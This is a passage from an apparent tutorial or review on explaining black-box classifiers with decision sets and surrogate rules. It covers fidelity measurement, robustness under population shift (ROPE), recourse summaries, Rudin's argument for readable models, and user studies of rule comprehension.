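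The method runs three programs for computing feature weights and keeps whichever gives the most accurate rules. One of them, Integrated Gradients, needs access to the network's internals, which a true black box does not allow. The other two, KernelSHAP and LIME, need only queries. Used alone, KernelSHAP left 95 networks without a complete explanation and LIME left 50, compared with 26 for Integrated Gradients. Someone who can only query a classifier will therefore probably get somewhat worse results than the main reported ones.

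The choice of program can also change the reasons people read. For one network that predicted whether people would give blood, *CFIRE* produced these two explanations:

| Weights from | Will not donate | Will donate |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Has given 250 to 4,250 ml of blood in total | Last gave 1 to 4 months ago, and has given 1,250 to 8,500 ml |
| Integrated Gradients | Last gave 0 to 23 months ago, and first gave 2 to 98 months ago | Has given 4,625 to 8,500 ml |

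The two explanations had almost the same precision, at 91.1% and 90.4%, but the time since the last donation appears only in the rule for donors in one and only in the rule for non-donors in the other. A user who saw only one explanation could easily draw too strong a conclusion about what the network relies on. The rules can also conflict. Someone who last gave three months ago and has given 2,000 ml satisfies both LIME rules, and *CFIRE* resolves such conflicts by applying the more accurate rule.

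### Recommending changes to whole groups

LORE suggests changes to one person. In *Beyond Individualized Recourse*, Rawal and Lakkaraju use a two-level set to summarise the changes that would help everyone a model has refused. The outer conditions describe groups, and each inner rule pairs people's current situation with a change that should reverse the decision. Here is an invented example for loans:

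| Group | Current situation | Recommended change |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | No job, asks for more than 5,000 | Find a job and ask for 5,000 or less |
| 30 or over | Income below 1,500 | Raise income to between 1,500 and 2,000 |

The score is higher for rules that apply to many refused people and change the model's decision, and lower for rules whose changes are harder to make. The format is most useful for comparing groups. In this example, younger applicants need to make two changes to be accepted and older applicants need to make one, a difference that a regulator might want to investigate.

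Each rule gives the same target to everyone it covers, however far they are from it. If the target is an income of 1,500, an applicant with an income of 1,450 needs a rise of 50, while one with 600 needs a rise of 900. The method also has to divide incomes into ranges before it can write such rules, and narrow ranges produce many more candidate rules to search.

*GLOBE-CE* (Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni, 2023) criticises existing methods as slow and unreliable, especially with many features or with continuous ones such as income. Its method finds one direction of change for a group and then calculates how far each person has to move along it. For example, the direction might be to borrow 200 less for every 100 of extra income, and one applicant might need a single step while another needs four. Comparing the number of steps across groups shows whether one group faces a greater burden than another.

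A direction is easier to fit to continuous features than a rule, but less convenient to read. An applicant can look up a target income in a recourse set, whereas with a direction someone has to query the model to find out how many steps are enough. In either case, the applicant should see the model's prediction for the proposed change before acting on it.

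## Measuring fidelity and knowing its limits

A user can check a decision set's label for one patient with a single query to the black box. Judging the whole explanation requires comparing the two models' labels for many patients to calculate fidelity, the rate at which they agree. Fidelity can be high overall while the explanation is often wrong for a particular group, and even perfect fidelity does not show which features the black box uses.

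### Which cases to count

The user should measure fidelity on cases not used to build the explanation. When a program chooses 20 rules from thousands of candidates, some will match the black box on those cases by chance, so fidelity measured on the same cases is too high. New cases are often easy to find, because the comparison needs only the black box's labels. A hospital with 10,000 spare patient records, but confirmed diagnoses for only 200 of them, can use all 10,000.

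The result also needs a baseline. Suppose a network labels 900 of 1,000 new patients "healthy" and 100 "depression". An explanation with no rules that always answers "healthy" has a fidelity of 90%. A decision set with a fidelity of 92% agrees on only 20 more patients, so it removes a fifth of the baseline's errors:

(92 − 90) / (100 − 90) = 20%

Splitting the figure by label shows where the remaining errors are:

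| Network's label | Patients | Decision set agrees | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 900 | 891 | 99% |
| Depression | 100 | 29 | 29% |
| All | 1,000 | 920 | 92% |

The decision set labels 38 patients "depression", and the network agrees on 29 of them, or 76%. A doctor can put some trust in a "depression" label from the rules, but the rules give that label to fewer than a third of the patients the network labels "depression". The review by Dembinsky and colleagues includes both kinds of calculation, as fidelity per class for unbalanced data and precision for individual rules.

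Groups of patients need the same treatment. Suppose another explanation has an overall fidelity of 95%, and a tenth of the patients are women of 50 or over:

| Group | Patients | Explanation agrees | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women of 50 or over | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Everyone else | 900 | 900 | 100% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

For the older women, the explanation predicts the classifier's output no better than a coin toss. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia et al., 2026) describes the same problem in statistical models of whole populations. The largest group dominates the fit, so a model can match the data well overall and still fail systematically for a minority.

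In a two-level decision set, each outer condition defines a group to check, and the people whom no rule covers form another. Users should also check groups that the rules never mention, since the program may have left out a distinction that the black box uses. Fidelity figures for small groups are rough. A fidelity of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points with 100 people and about 20 with 25. Anyone who checks dozens of groups will find a few that look bad by chance, so a low figure is worth confirming on new records.

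For someone looking for a black box's mistakes, fidelity matters most on the cases the model gets wrong. The text-classifier scorecards described earlier were much less faithful on those cases than overall.

### Results since 2017

The early fidelity figures for two-level decision sets come from a five-layer neural network and the depression data. In the 2019 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues, MUSE needed an average of ten predicates per rule to reach a fidelity of about 80%, at most half as many as its rivals. Its advantage was in rule length, because IDS did about as well for a given number of rules. The 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues reports about 85% for BETA at the same rule length, and neither paper explains the difference. BETA also reached 85% with five outer conditions, while LIME needed about 20 local models.

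The rules' coverage of 95% to 98% is partly a result of the settings, at least for MUSE, whose tuning procedure required coverage of 95% or more.

These results are hard to judge because the papers do not report how often the network gave its most common label, break fidelity down by group, or mention a separate test set. Ten predicates per rule is also a lot to read. The rules in the printed depression example average five or six predicates, depending on how one counts the "Default" block.

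More recent fidelity results vary widely, even for a single method and black box. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) extracts rules from language models that judge whether text is harmful. For one of these models, fidelity ranged from 71% to 98% across five datasets, so fidelity on one dataset does not reliably predict fidelity on another.

A longer explanation is not necessarily more faithful. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) explains classifiers that label the points of a network, such as scientific papers linked by citations. On a network of medical papers, its method reached a fidelity of 99.9% with 31 rules, while a competing method reached 69.7% with 153.

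### When two features always agree

Suppose that 500 of 1,000 patients have both insomnia and tiredness and the other 500 have neither. The network labels every tired patient "depression" and does not use insomnia. An explanation has one rule, "if insomnia, then depression", and the default label "healthy". Its fidelity is 100% on both training and held-out patients, even though it names the wrong symptom.

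The mistake matters when the two symptoms stop occurring together. Fidelity here equals the share of patients who have both symptoms or neither. If a new clinic sees many shift workers, and 30% of its patients have only one of the two symptoms, fidelity there is 70%. If the symptoms are unrelated and each affects half the patients, fidelity is 50%. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2020) use an abstract version of this example to argue that fidelity on one population is not enough.

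As in the earlier example of the Californian borrowers, new queries can settle the question. Two are enough here, one about a patient with only insomnia and one about a patient with only tiredness:

| Insomnia only | Tiredness only | What the network responds to |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Depression | Tiredness |
| Depression | Healthy | Insomnia |
| Depression | Depression | Either symptom |
| Healthy | Healthy | Both together |

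With many features there are too many combinations to try, so users have to concentrate on the features whose role they care about.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a dispute of this kind over COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that the model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, and that COMPAS may combine them in ways ProPublica's linear model could not capture. A surrogate can therefore depend on race even if the program it imitates does not. Rudin suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

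Features don't have to match perfectly for this to happen. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) compares rules learned from different parts of the same breast-cancer data. Of the patients covered by at least one of two such rules, 98.7% satisfied both. The rules shared two measurements, but one also used the error in the tumour's radius, while the other used the error in its area and a product of two further measurements. These rules came from readable models, not surrogates, but a program fitting rules to a black box's labels would also have to choose between nearly equivalent rules. The two *CFIRE* explanations of a blood-donation network in the previous section differed more but had almost equal precision.

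Two equally accurate black boxes can give the same label for different reasons, which researchers call the Rashomon effect. Some of these black boxes are harder to explain than others, so a method's good result on one network may be due to luck. This is why *CFIRE* was tested on 50 networks per dataset.

Comparisons of surrogates now measure whether a surrogate uses the same features as the black box separately from whether it predicts the same labels. In Mairhöfer and colleagues' comparison, inTrees led on label agreement, as described earlier, but in simulations with class labels MRT came closest to the forest's use of variables. MRT simply selects the tree in the forest that is most similar to the others. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports a similar gap for language models. Agreement between an open model's answers and a closed model's did not guarantee that the same parts of the input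 affected both models' answers.

Lakkaraju and Bastani found in 2020 that high-fidelity explanations can lead experts to trust a model they would reject if they saw the model itself.

### Fitting an explanation to the worst case

ROPE (Robust Post hoc Explanations), the method in the 2020 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues, tries to find explanations that stay faithful when the population changes. An ordinary surrogate minimises its average error on the cases at hand. ROPE starts from a set Δ of possible changes to the features and minimises the error under the worst of them:

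min over E of [ max over δ in Δ of the average of ℓ(E(x + δ), B(x + δ)) ]

Here E is the explanation, B is the black box, x is a case, and δ is the same change applied to every case. For class labels, the loss ℓ can be 1 when the labels differ and 0 when they agree. The set Δ contains changes that alter a few features by a limited amount.

The worst shared change is hard to compute, so ROPE lets each case have its own worst change and then takes the average:

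min over E of [ the average of max over δ in Δ of ℓ(E(x + δ), B(x + δ)) ]

This second error is never smaller than the first, so an explanation that does well on it also does well under any shared change. However, it can overstate the worst case for a shared change. If one change causes errors for 10% of people and another causes errors for a different 10%, the worst shared change gives an error of 10%, while the second error is 20%.

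In the insomnia example, suppose the possible changes are adding or removing one symptom. Adding or removing tiredness makes the insomnia rule disagree with the network for every patient, so the rule's worst-case error is 100%. A rule about tiredness has a worst-case error of zero. The objective therefore distinguishes between two explanations that both had perfect ordinary fidelity.

A general result supports this for black boxes that return numbers. If the second error is at most ε, then a small change to any one feature changes the outputs of the explanation and the black box by amounts that differ by at most 2ε on average. Ordinary fidelity does not guarantee this.

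### The shortcut for decision sets

ROPE can fit a linear model to this objective by gradually adjusting the model's weights. A decision set has no weights, so Lakkaraju and colleagues instead draw k possible changes at random. For each person a rule covers, their program counts a disagreement if any of the k changes makes the black box's label differ from the rule's. It then looks for a limited number of rules that cover many people with few disagreements.

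For simplicity, the program checks only whether a rule covers the original person, not the changed one. This removes the benefit in the insomnia example, where the insomnia rule and the tiredness rule cover the same 500 people. Removing tiredness changes the network's label for all of them, so each rule gets 500 disagreements. The formula depends only on whom a rule covers and which label it assigns, so it cannot distinguish two rules that assign the same label to the same people in the data, which is the problem that motivated the method. It instead gives better scores to rules covering people whose labels stay the same after small changes.

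The submodularity guarantee would hold without this shortcut, although Lakkaraju and colleagues say the shortcut makes it possible. If the program also checked each rule on the changed cases, and used the same list of changes throughout, each rule would still have a fixed number of disagreements regardless of the other rules in the set. The insomnia rule would then get 1,000 disagreements and the tiredness rule none.

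### What happened in another state

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested ROPE on data with two natural groups: defendants from two states, students from two school districts and patients from two counties. They built each explanation from one group and measured its fidelity on both. The black box in this table is a five-layer neural network, and the first figure in each cell is for the group used for fitting:

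| Method | Bail | Graduation | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE | 0.75 → 0.59 | 0.66 → 0.51 | 0.79 → 0.61 |
| ROPE, one decision set | 0.64 → 0.61 | 0.65 → 0.63 | 0.73 → 0.69 |
| ROPE, several local sets | 0.82 → 0.77 | 0.73 → 0.71 | 0.84 → 0.78 |

MUSE lost 15 to 18 percentage points of fidelity in the new group, and ROPE's single set lost two to four. On the bail data, the single set started so much lower that it finished only two points ahead of MUSE, but its advantage was larger on the other two datasets. The pattern was similar for other black boxes. With a support vector machine, MUSE fell from 0.86 to 0.64 on the bail data, and ROPE's single set fell from 0.84 to 0.82.

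The local version had the highest fidelity in both groups. It divides the cases into clusters, fits a decision set to each, and explains the prediction for a new person with the set whose cluster centre is nearest. It is harder to use on paper than a two-level set because the reader has to calculate which centre is nearest, whereas they can see at once whether a patient is under 50. The clusters themselves may be responsible for much of the high fidelity, but the experiment did not include a version that used them without the worst-case objective.

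The size of MUSE's drop is also uncertain, because the first figures come from the training data and so partly reflect rules that fit by chance. A held-out sample from the first state would have shown how much of the drop was due to the move. The figures also need a baseline. Each task had two labels, so always predicting the black box's most common label in the new group would score at least 50%. MUSE's 51% on the graduation data is at most one point better than that.

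Lakkaraju and colleagues also tested whether the explanations recovered the black box's own rules. They trained a decision set on one group's bail data, treated it as the black box, and built explanations of it from the other group's data. ROPE's single set shared about 6.2 rules with the original, and MUSE's shared about 4.4. They do not report how many rules the original had, so it is unclear how complete either explanation was. Still, measuring fidelity cannot replace this kind of test, and ROPE did better on it despite the flaw in its formula.

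### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin thinks it is better to use a readable model from the start for high-stakes decisions. A readable model is its own explanation, so the explanation can't differ from the model. A surrogate with 90% fidelity disagrees with the black box on one case in ten, and if it agreed on every case, nobody would need the black box. With a surrogate, anyone who finds a problem also has to check two models instead of one.

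Complicated models also invite mistakes in use. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. If staff enter 1% of them wrongly, the chance that a form with 130 entries contains at least one mistake is

1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 73%

According to Rudin, a model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) summarises and then answers the case made by some critics of surrogates. They argue that an explanation fitted after the fact matches a black box's reasoning only by chance, gives doctors a false sense of understanding, and may add biases of its own that make the black box's biases harder to find.

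"Only by chance" is too strong for a surrogate that keeps agreeing with the black box when someone changes one feature at a time. Querying the black box once for a patient's label and comparing it with the surrogate's label also partly answers Rudin's point about the unknown 10%. This check doesn't show whether the surrogate's reason is right, so the objection about features remains.

The argument that perfect fidelity would make the black box unnecessary holds only if the reader can choose which model to use. A hospital can, but a regulator or a defendant usually has to deal with a program someone else chose. Guarantees short of perfect fidelity can also be useful. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* points out that a surrogate can offer guarantees between agreement on a finite sample and agreement on every possible input.

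*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) replies to Rudin that researchers should refine and validate post-hoc explanations rather than abandon them. It argues that even a model's unjustified behaviour can be informative once people see it. For example, the trees extracted from the breast-cancer forests in an earlier section exposed a feature that gave away the answer, and a doctor could use that discovery without trusting every branch. The surrogate only had to raise a suspicion that someone could check, which is much easier than justifying a decision about a patient.

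### How much accuracy a readable model gives up

Rudin also uses empirical evidence to argue that readable models need not be less accurate, at least for tables of meaningful features such as age or past convictions. In a project on New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms Rudin tried differed by at most 1% in performance, and being able to read the models helped the team correct the data and improve the predictions.

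The 2016 results of Lakkaraju and colleagues mostly support this. They trained IDS and other models directly on true outcomes and compared how well each ranked cases, using AUC:

| Model | Bail | Students | Diseases |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDS | 69.78 | 75.12 | 61.19 |
| CN2 | 71.02 | 76.36 | 64.78 |
| Single decision tree | 70.08 | 75.31 | 63.28 |
| Random forest, 50 trees | 70.87 | 77.12 | 63.92 |
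| Boosted trees, 50 trees | 71.23 | 77.18 | 64.21 |

IDS scored about one and a half points below boosted trees on the bail data, two on the student data and three on the disease data. CN2, which also produces unordered rules, almost matched boosted trees on the first two and beat them on the third. But its rules for the disease data were much longer, with 38 rules averaging 9.78 conditions each. That is about 370 conditions in all, compared with about 38 for IDS. IDS's lower scores therefore seem to come more from keeping the rules short than from using rules.

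The comparison may somewhat favor the readable models. The ensembles had only 50 trees, and Lakkaraju and colleagues stopped splitting a branch when its leaves would hold less than 1% of the data. Larger ensembles with finer splits might have done better.

In the 2026 study by Liu and Yang, the black boxes had no advantage at all. They trained four kinds of model on stroke patients and tested them on about 7,600 patients who joined the trial later. On the same measure of ranking, now on a scale from 0.5 to 1, the results were:

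| Model | Death or dependency | Death |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.794 | 0.794 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.794 | 0.794 |
| Boosted trees | 0.792 | 0.792 |
| Neural network | 0.791 | 0.789 |

The first two are comparatively readable. The logistic regression adds up the effects of the patient's features, with curves for age, blood pressure and time since the stroke. The explainable boosting machine adds up one curve for each feature and a few for pairs of features.

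Post-hoc explanations of the models took more reading. The surrogates that GPT-6 Astra wrote had a median of 128 terms. An analyst's surrogates, which used the same kinds of terms as the logistic regression, had a median of 42 but were less faithful.

Liu and Yang also checked whether unexpected patterns in the models held in patients. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 such patterns in the models without planted flaws, and 68 (11%) held in the later patients, compared with 6% of random feature pairs. Most of these patterns were probably noise that the models had learned, so even an accurate description of a model can mislead a doctor who reads it as medical knowledge.

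A surrogate is also a poor substitute for a readable model trained on the true outcomes. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) studied neural networks that predict numbers and found high-fidelity surrogates that missed what made the networks better than simple models. Some of these surrogates were less accurate than linear models trained directly on the data. The same can happen with class labels. If a black box classifies 90% of cases correctly and a surrogate agrees with it on 95%, the surrogate's accuracy can be anywhere from 85% to 95%. A readable model with 88% accuracy might be better or worse than the surrogate, and comparing them requires testing both against true outcomes.

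When the data is a table of meaningful features, an organisation that can choose its model should train a readable one first and compare it with a black box on held-out cases. If the difference is a point or two of AUC, as it was for bail, the readable model is usually the better choice for a decision that someone may have to justify. The evidence here does not show whether this also holds for images or free text, where the features themselves may be hard to read.

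## Testing whether people read the rules correctly

Fidelity measures how often the decision set and the black box assign the same label, so it does not show whether people understand the rules. In the published experiments, most people read short decision sets correctly and made fewer mistakes with them than with decision lists. There is no good evidence that decision sets are easier to read than trees, and few experiments have tested whether readers can predict the black box's labels.

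### Decision sets and decision lists

For their 2016 study of IDS, Lakkaraju and colleagues recruited 47 students from a data-mining course at Stanford. Each student saw either a decision set from IDS or a decision list from Bayesian Decision Lists, both built from the six-disease patient records described earlier. The students already knew how "and", "or" and "else" work in rules, so they were probably better prepared than most doctors or judges.

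Each student answered 12 questions. Ten were true-or-false questions that gave a few facts about a patient and asked whether these were enough to be certain of a disease. For example, knowing that a patient smokes and has a respiratory illness is not enough to be certain of lung cancer, because the rule printed in the paper also requires the patient to be at least 50. The other two questions asked for a written description of the patients with a particular disease. Two people marked each description, and the researchers excluded the roughly one in ten on which they disagreed.

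| | Decision set | Decision list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct true-or-false answers | 97% | 82% |
| Time per true-or-false question | 28 seconds | 36 seconds |
| Correct descriptions | 81% | 17% |
| Time per correct description | 113 seconds | 397 seconds |
| Words per correct description | 31 | 121 |

Students who made mistakes with the decision set usually described only one of several rules for a disease or left out one of a rule's conditions. Students with the list tended to describe only one rule too. They also forgot that a rule applies only when the earlier ones fail, or brought in other diseases, writing for instance that a patient without a diagnosis of lung cancer is likely to have depression.

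The written task was bound to be harder with a list, because a full description of a disease near the bottom has to exclude every rule above it. The two models also differed in content, so the experiment compared two particular models as well as two formats. A rule in the decision set had about three conditions on average, while a reader of the list had to consider more than eight per rule, counting those in the rules above. The list also had no rule for two of the six diseases.

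The differences in accuracy are too large to be due to chance, but some of the other figures are less reliable. If half the students saw the list, that half wrote about 47 descriptions, of which about eight were correct. The averages of 397 seconds and 121 words come from those eight. The gap of eight seconds on the true-or-false questions is only about twice its standard error.

Conflicts between rules also complicate the test. A patient who satisfies the lung-cancer rule may satisfy the diabetes rule too, like the 62-year-old smoker in the first section, so a careful student could answer that lung cancer is not certain. Lakkaraju and colleagues write that every true-or-false question had an unambiguous answer, but they do not discuss such cases.

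### The MUSE experiments

In 2019, Lakkaraju and colleagues tested explanations of the neural network trained on the depression data. They randomly gave each of 33 people an explanation from MUSE, IDS or Bayesian Decision Lists, and asked five questions about it. Another 11 people answered the same questions using MUSE explanations tailored to each question. For a question about a patient who smokes and doesn't exercise, for example, the outer conditions used smoking and exercise.

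| Explanation | Correct answers | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|
| MUSE | 94.5% | 160 seconds |
| IDS | 89.2% | 231 seconds |
| Bayesian Decision Lists | 83.7% | 369 seconds |
| MUSE, tailored to the question | 98.3% | 78 seconds |

The 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues has the same figures for BETA and the same group sizes. The two papers almost certainly describe the same study, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

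The samples are very small. If 11 people saw each of the first three explanations, each group gave 55 answers, of which about 52, 49 and 46 were correct. MUSE's lead over IDS is therefore about three answers. A study would need about 410 answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. The differences in time are larger, but the papers give no margins of error for them.

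The result for tailored explanations is a best case because the researchers knew each question before they chose the features. The 78 seconds don't include the time a doctor would need to work out which features matter, request a new explanation and wait for it.

One of the sample questions also shows that the correct answer can depend on the default label. The question is whether a 65-year-old woman is certain to be labelled "healthy" and, if not, what else must be true of her. As the first section explained, the printed rules alone guarantee this label only if she has none of the four features they test for her group. But if the default label is "healthy", it is enough that she isn't tired, since the only rule that labels women of her age "depression" requires tiredness. A reader needs to know the default to give this second answer.

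Lakkaraju and colleagues also planned to compare MUSE with LIME, but a few test subjects found it almost impossible to answer such questions with LIME, which does not specify where each of its linear models applies. They instead asked 12 people which explanation they would rather use for these questions, a task LIME was not designed for, and all 12 chose MUSE.

In both the IDS and the MUSE studies, the developers of the method designed the questions themselves. Neither study included a decision tree.

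### Comparisons with trees and tables

Bastani and colleagues compared their extracted trees with other formats in a study of 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning. Every student used every model. In the first part, which covered the random forest that predicts diabetes risk, the students answered five questions with a tree of 31 nodes and five with a list of eight rules and an "else". Although the tree was much larger, their answers were more accurate with it on average (p = 0.02).

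One question about the list asked what other information is needed to classify patients aged 41 to 52 who take a certain arthritis medicine. The first rule labels everyone under 41 "low risk", the second labels anyone on a certain painkiller "high risk", and the third labels anyone on the arthritis medicine "low risk". The only missing fact is therefore whether the patient takes the painkiller. Only 65% of students got this right, compared with 91% for the corresponding question about the tree. Bastani and colleagues had to adapt the questions to each model, so some of the gap may be due to the wording.

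The second part compared a tree of 15 nodes with a decision set for balancing a pole on a cart. The students were about equally accurate with both. However, this result is not evidence about unordered rules, because the students were instructed to apply the topmost rule when several matched. That makes the decision set a list with the word "else" left out. The order determined the answer to one of the three questions, in which the cart's position and speed matched one rule for "left" and a later one for "right".

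Decision tables may be easier to read than either format. A decision table sets out combinations of conditions in a grid, with a label for each. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), by Huysmans and colleagues, compared these tables with binary trees, ordinary if-then rules and "oblique" rules, whose conditions combine several features in one formula. People were more accurate, faster and more confident with tables, and clearly preferred them. A decision set can be laid out in a similar way, with a column for each feature, but the advantage may be smaller if the rules overlap, because readers have to look for more than one matching row.

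### What slows readers of decision sets down

The studies so far compare whole explanations, so they do not show which properties make an explanation hard to read. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) wrote decision sets by hand and varied one or two properties at a time. The rules described which foods or medicines suited imaginary aliens, so nobody could answer from prior knowledge. The researchers recruited 900 people online and analysed results from the 367 who passed a practice test and did not pause for long during a question.

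They measured how much longer people took to reach a correct answer after each of these changes:

| Change to the decision set | Medicines | Foods |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 seconds | 1.0 seconds |
| One more item in each line's answer | 2.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| One more concept | 6.0 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| Defining concepts by name instead of writing them out | 13.0 seconds | 7.9 seconds |
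| One more appearance of each condition | 1.9 seconds | 0.9 seconds |

A concept here is a combination of conditions that appears in several rules. In a medical explanation, for example, "frail" might mean "over 80, or over 70 and recently in hospital". An explanation can define the term once and reuse it, or repeat the conditions in each rule. Lage and colleagues expected people to be faster with named concepts, but people were faster with the conditions written out. The researchers suggest that the definitions may have made the rules harder to scan.

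The effect in the last row of the table was not statistically significant in either version, so repeated conditions seem to slow readers down very little. This is a reason to doubt the value of MUSE's penalty on features that appear in both outer and inner conditions. The evidence is indirect, though, because Lage and colleagues varied repetition between lines, not between headings and the rules beneath them.

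None of these changes had a clear effect on accuracy. This may be because the researchers told people to put accuracy before speed, so harder rules took longer instead of causing more mistakes. But people made more mistakes and took about 9 to 21 seconds longer when they had to work out whether changing one fact would alter the result than when they had to apply the rules to a case. The longest decision set had only ten lines, so the results do not show how people would cope with 20 rules of ten conditions each.

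### Predicting the black box itself

In all these experiments, an answer counted as correct if it followed from the explanation. Bastani and colleagues also checked whether the correct answers were true of the black box. For questions about a group's label, they found the label the forest gave most often to patients in that group. For questions about a change, such as giving up smoking, they calculated whether it lowered the forest's predictions on average. Apart from a question about missing information, which is not counted here, all four answers based on the diabetes tree were true of the forest, as were three of the four based on the list. In the cart experiment, all the answers based on either explanation were true of the black box. This check is useful, but a handful of questions is too few to tell which format is more reliable.

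In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) had people directly predict the outputs of two small neural networks, one for wine quality and one for whether mushrooms are edible. Each network used six features. The 340 participants saw a decision tree with two or three levels of tests, a set of weights to multiply and add up, or a mixture of the two. They predicted the network's label for 40 cases, sometimes with the explanation in view and sometimes from memory. The labels were evenly split, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

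| Explanation | Wine | Mushrooms |
|---|---|---|
| Tree in view | 74.8% | 78.7% |
| Tree from memory | 63.9% | 63.9% |

Trees were much less useful when people worked from memory. Weights gave better results than trees for wine from memory (72.3%), but worse results for mushrooms with the explanation in view (65.6%). Rawshan and colleagues note that earlier comparisons of rules and weights also produced conflicting results, and conclude that the better choice depends on the data and the task.

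They chose the cases so that each explanation agreed with the network on 90% of them. Someone who followed the tree perfectly would therefore score 90%. If people follow it in a share r of cases, and their mistakes are unrelated to the tree's, their accuracy is

0.9r + 0.1(1 − r)

because going against the tree gives the right answer when the tree is wrong. By this calculation, people followed the tree in about 81% of the wine cases and 86% of the mushroom cases. Many of their errors therefore came from how they used the tree, even though it was small and in front of them.

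The participants then tried to reverse the network's label by changing one feature. For wine, people who had seen the tree succeeded with 26.8% of their changes, compared with 43.6% for people who had seen the weights. For mushrooms, there was no significant difference. Rawshan and colleagues found that the wine tree's thresholds poorly matched the points where the network's label changes. A change that crosses a threshold in the tree may therefore leave the network's label the same, much like the unreliable changes that LORE produced.

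The results may also overstate how well ordinary people read the rules. Rawshan and colleagues excluded another 300 people who failed a simple comprehension test, and Lage and colleagues excluded more than half of their recruits. Some of these people were probably rushing to get paid, but the published accuracy is only for people who had already shown they could read the format. A hospital using these explanations can't exclude doctors who fail such a test.

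### A practical test

Anyone who plans to use a decision set can test it on a small group of its intended readers. These readers should see exactly what they will see in practice, including the default label and the method for settling conflicts between rules. Someone who did not build the explanation should write the test questions, preferably before seeing the rules.

The questions should cover the mistakes that people made in these studies. The examples below use the depression rules from the first section and assume that the default label is "healthy":

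| What it tests | Question | Answer from the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Applying a rule | What label does a man of 40 get if he has past depression, insomnia, melancholy and tiredness? | Depression |
| Using the default | What label does a woman of 60 get if insomnia and tiredness are her only symptoms? | Healthy, because no rule covers her |
| Noticing missing facts | A woman of 30 has gained weight and has melancholy. Is "depression" certain? | No |
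| Ignoring irrelevant facts | Does family history affect the label of a man of 40? | No |
| Not reading "if" as "only if" | Have all men under 50 with the label "healthy" had depression before? | No, because some get the default label |
| Finding every rule for a label | Which women of 50 or over get the label "depression"? | Those with a family history, melancholy and tiredness but no insomnia |
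| Predicting a change | Would the first man's label change if he were not tired? | Yes, to "healthy" |

*Editable XAI* (2026) used similar questions to screen participants. For example, after reading a rule about income, they judged whether only people over 40 could count as having a high income. If two rules in the decision set conflict, the test should also include a patient who satisfies both.

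A score of 85% is hard to interpret without a comparison. One group should get the decision set, and another a decision tree with about the same fidelity. A third could get no rules, only a sample of patients with the black box's labels, to show whether the rules help. People should be assigned to groups at random, and every group should answer the same questions. Detecting a difference between 80% and 90% takes about 200 answers per group, or 20 people with ten questions each. In practice it takes more people, because someone who misunderstands the format is likely to get several questions wrong.

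The last step is to mark every answer a second time, against the black box. A question about one patient's label takes one query with all the patient's features filled in, and a question about a change takes two, one before the change and one after. If the rules imply that some facts guarantee a label, the tester can query many realistic patients who share those facts, and a single exception disproves the guarantee. As in a fidelity test, the tester should draw the patients at random from new records, because the rules may happen to get hand-picked examples right.

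The two scores show what needs fixing. Suppose readers apply the rules correctly in 95% of cases, and the rules have a fidelity of 85%. With two labels and unrelated mistakes, readers will predict the black box correctly in

0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 81.5%

of cases. Clearer rules could raise this to 85% at most. Raising fidelity to 95% would bring it to 90.5%, provided the more faithful rules were just as easy to read.
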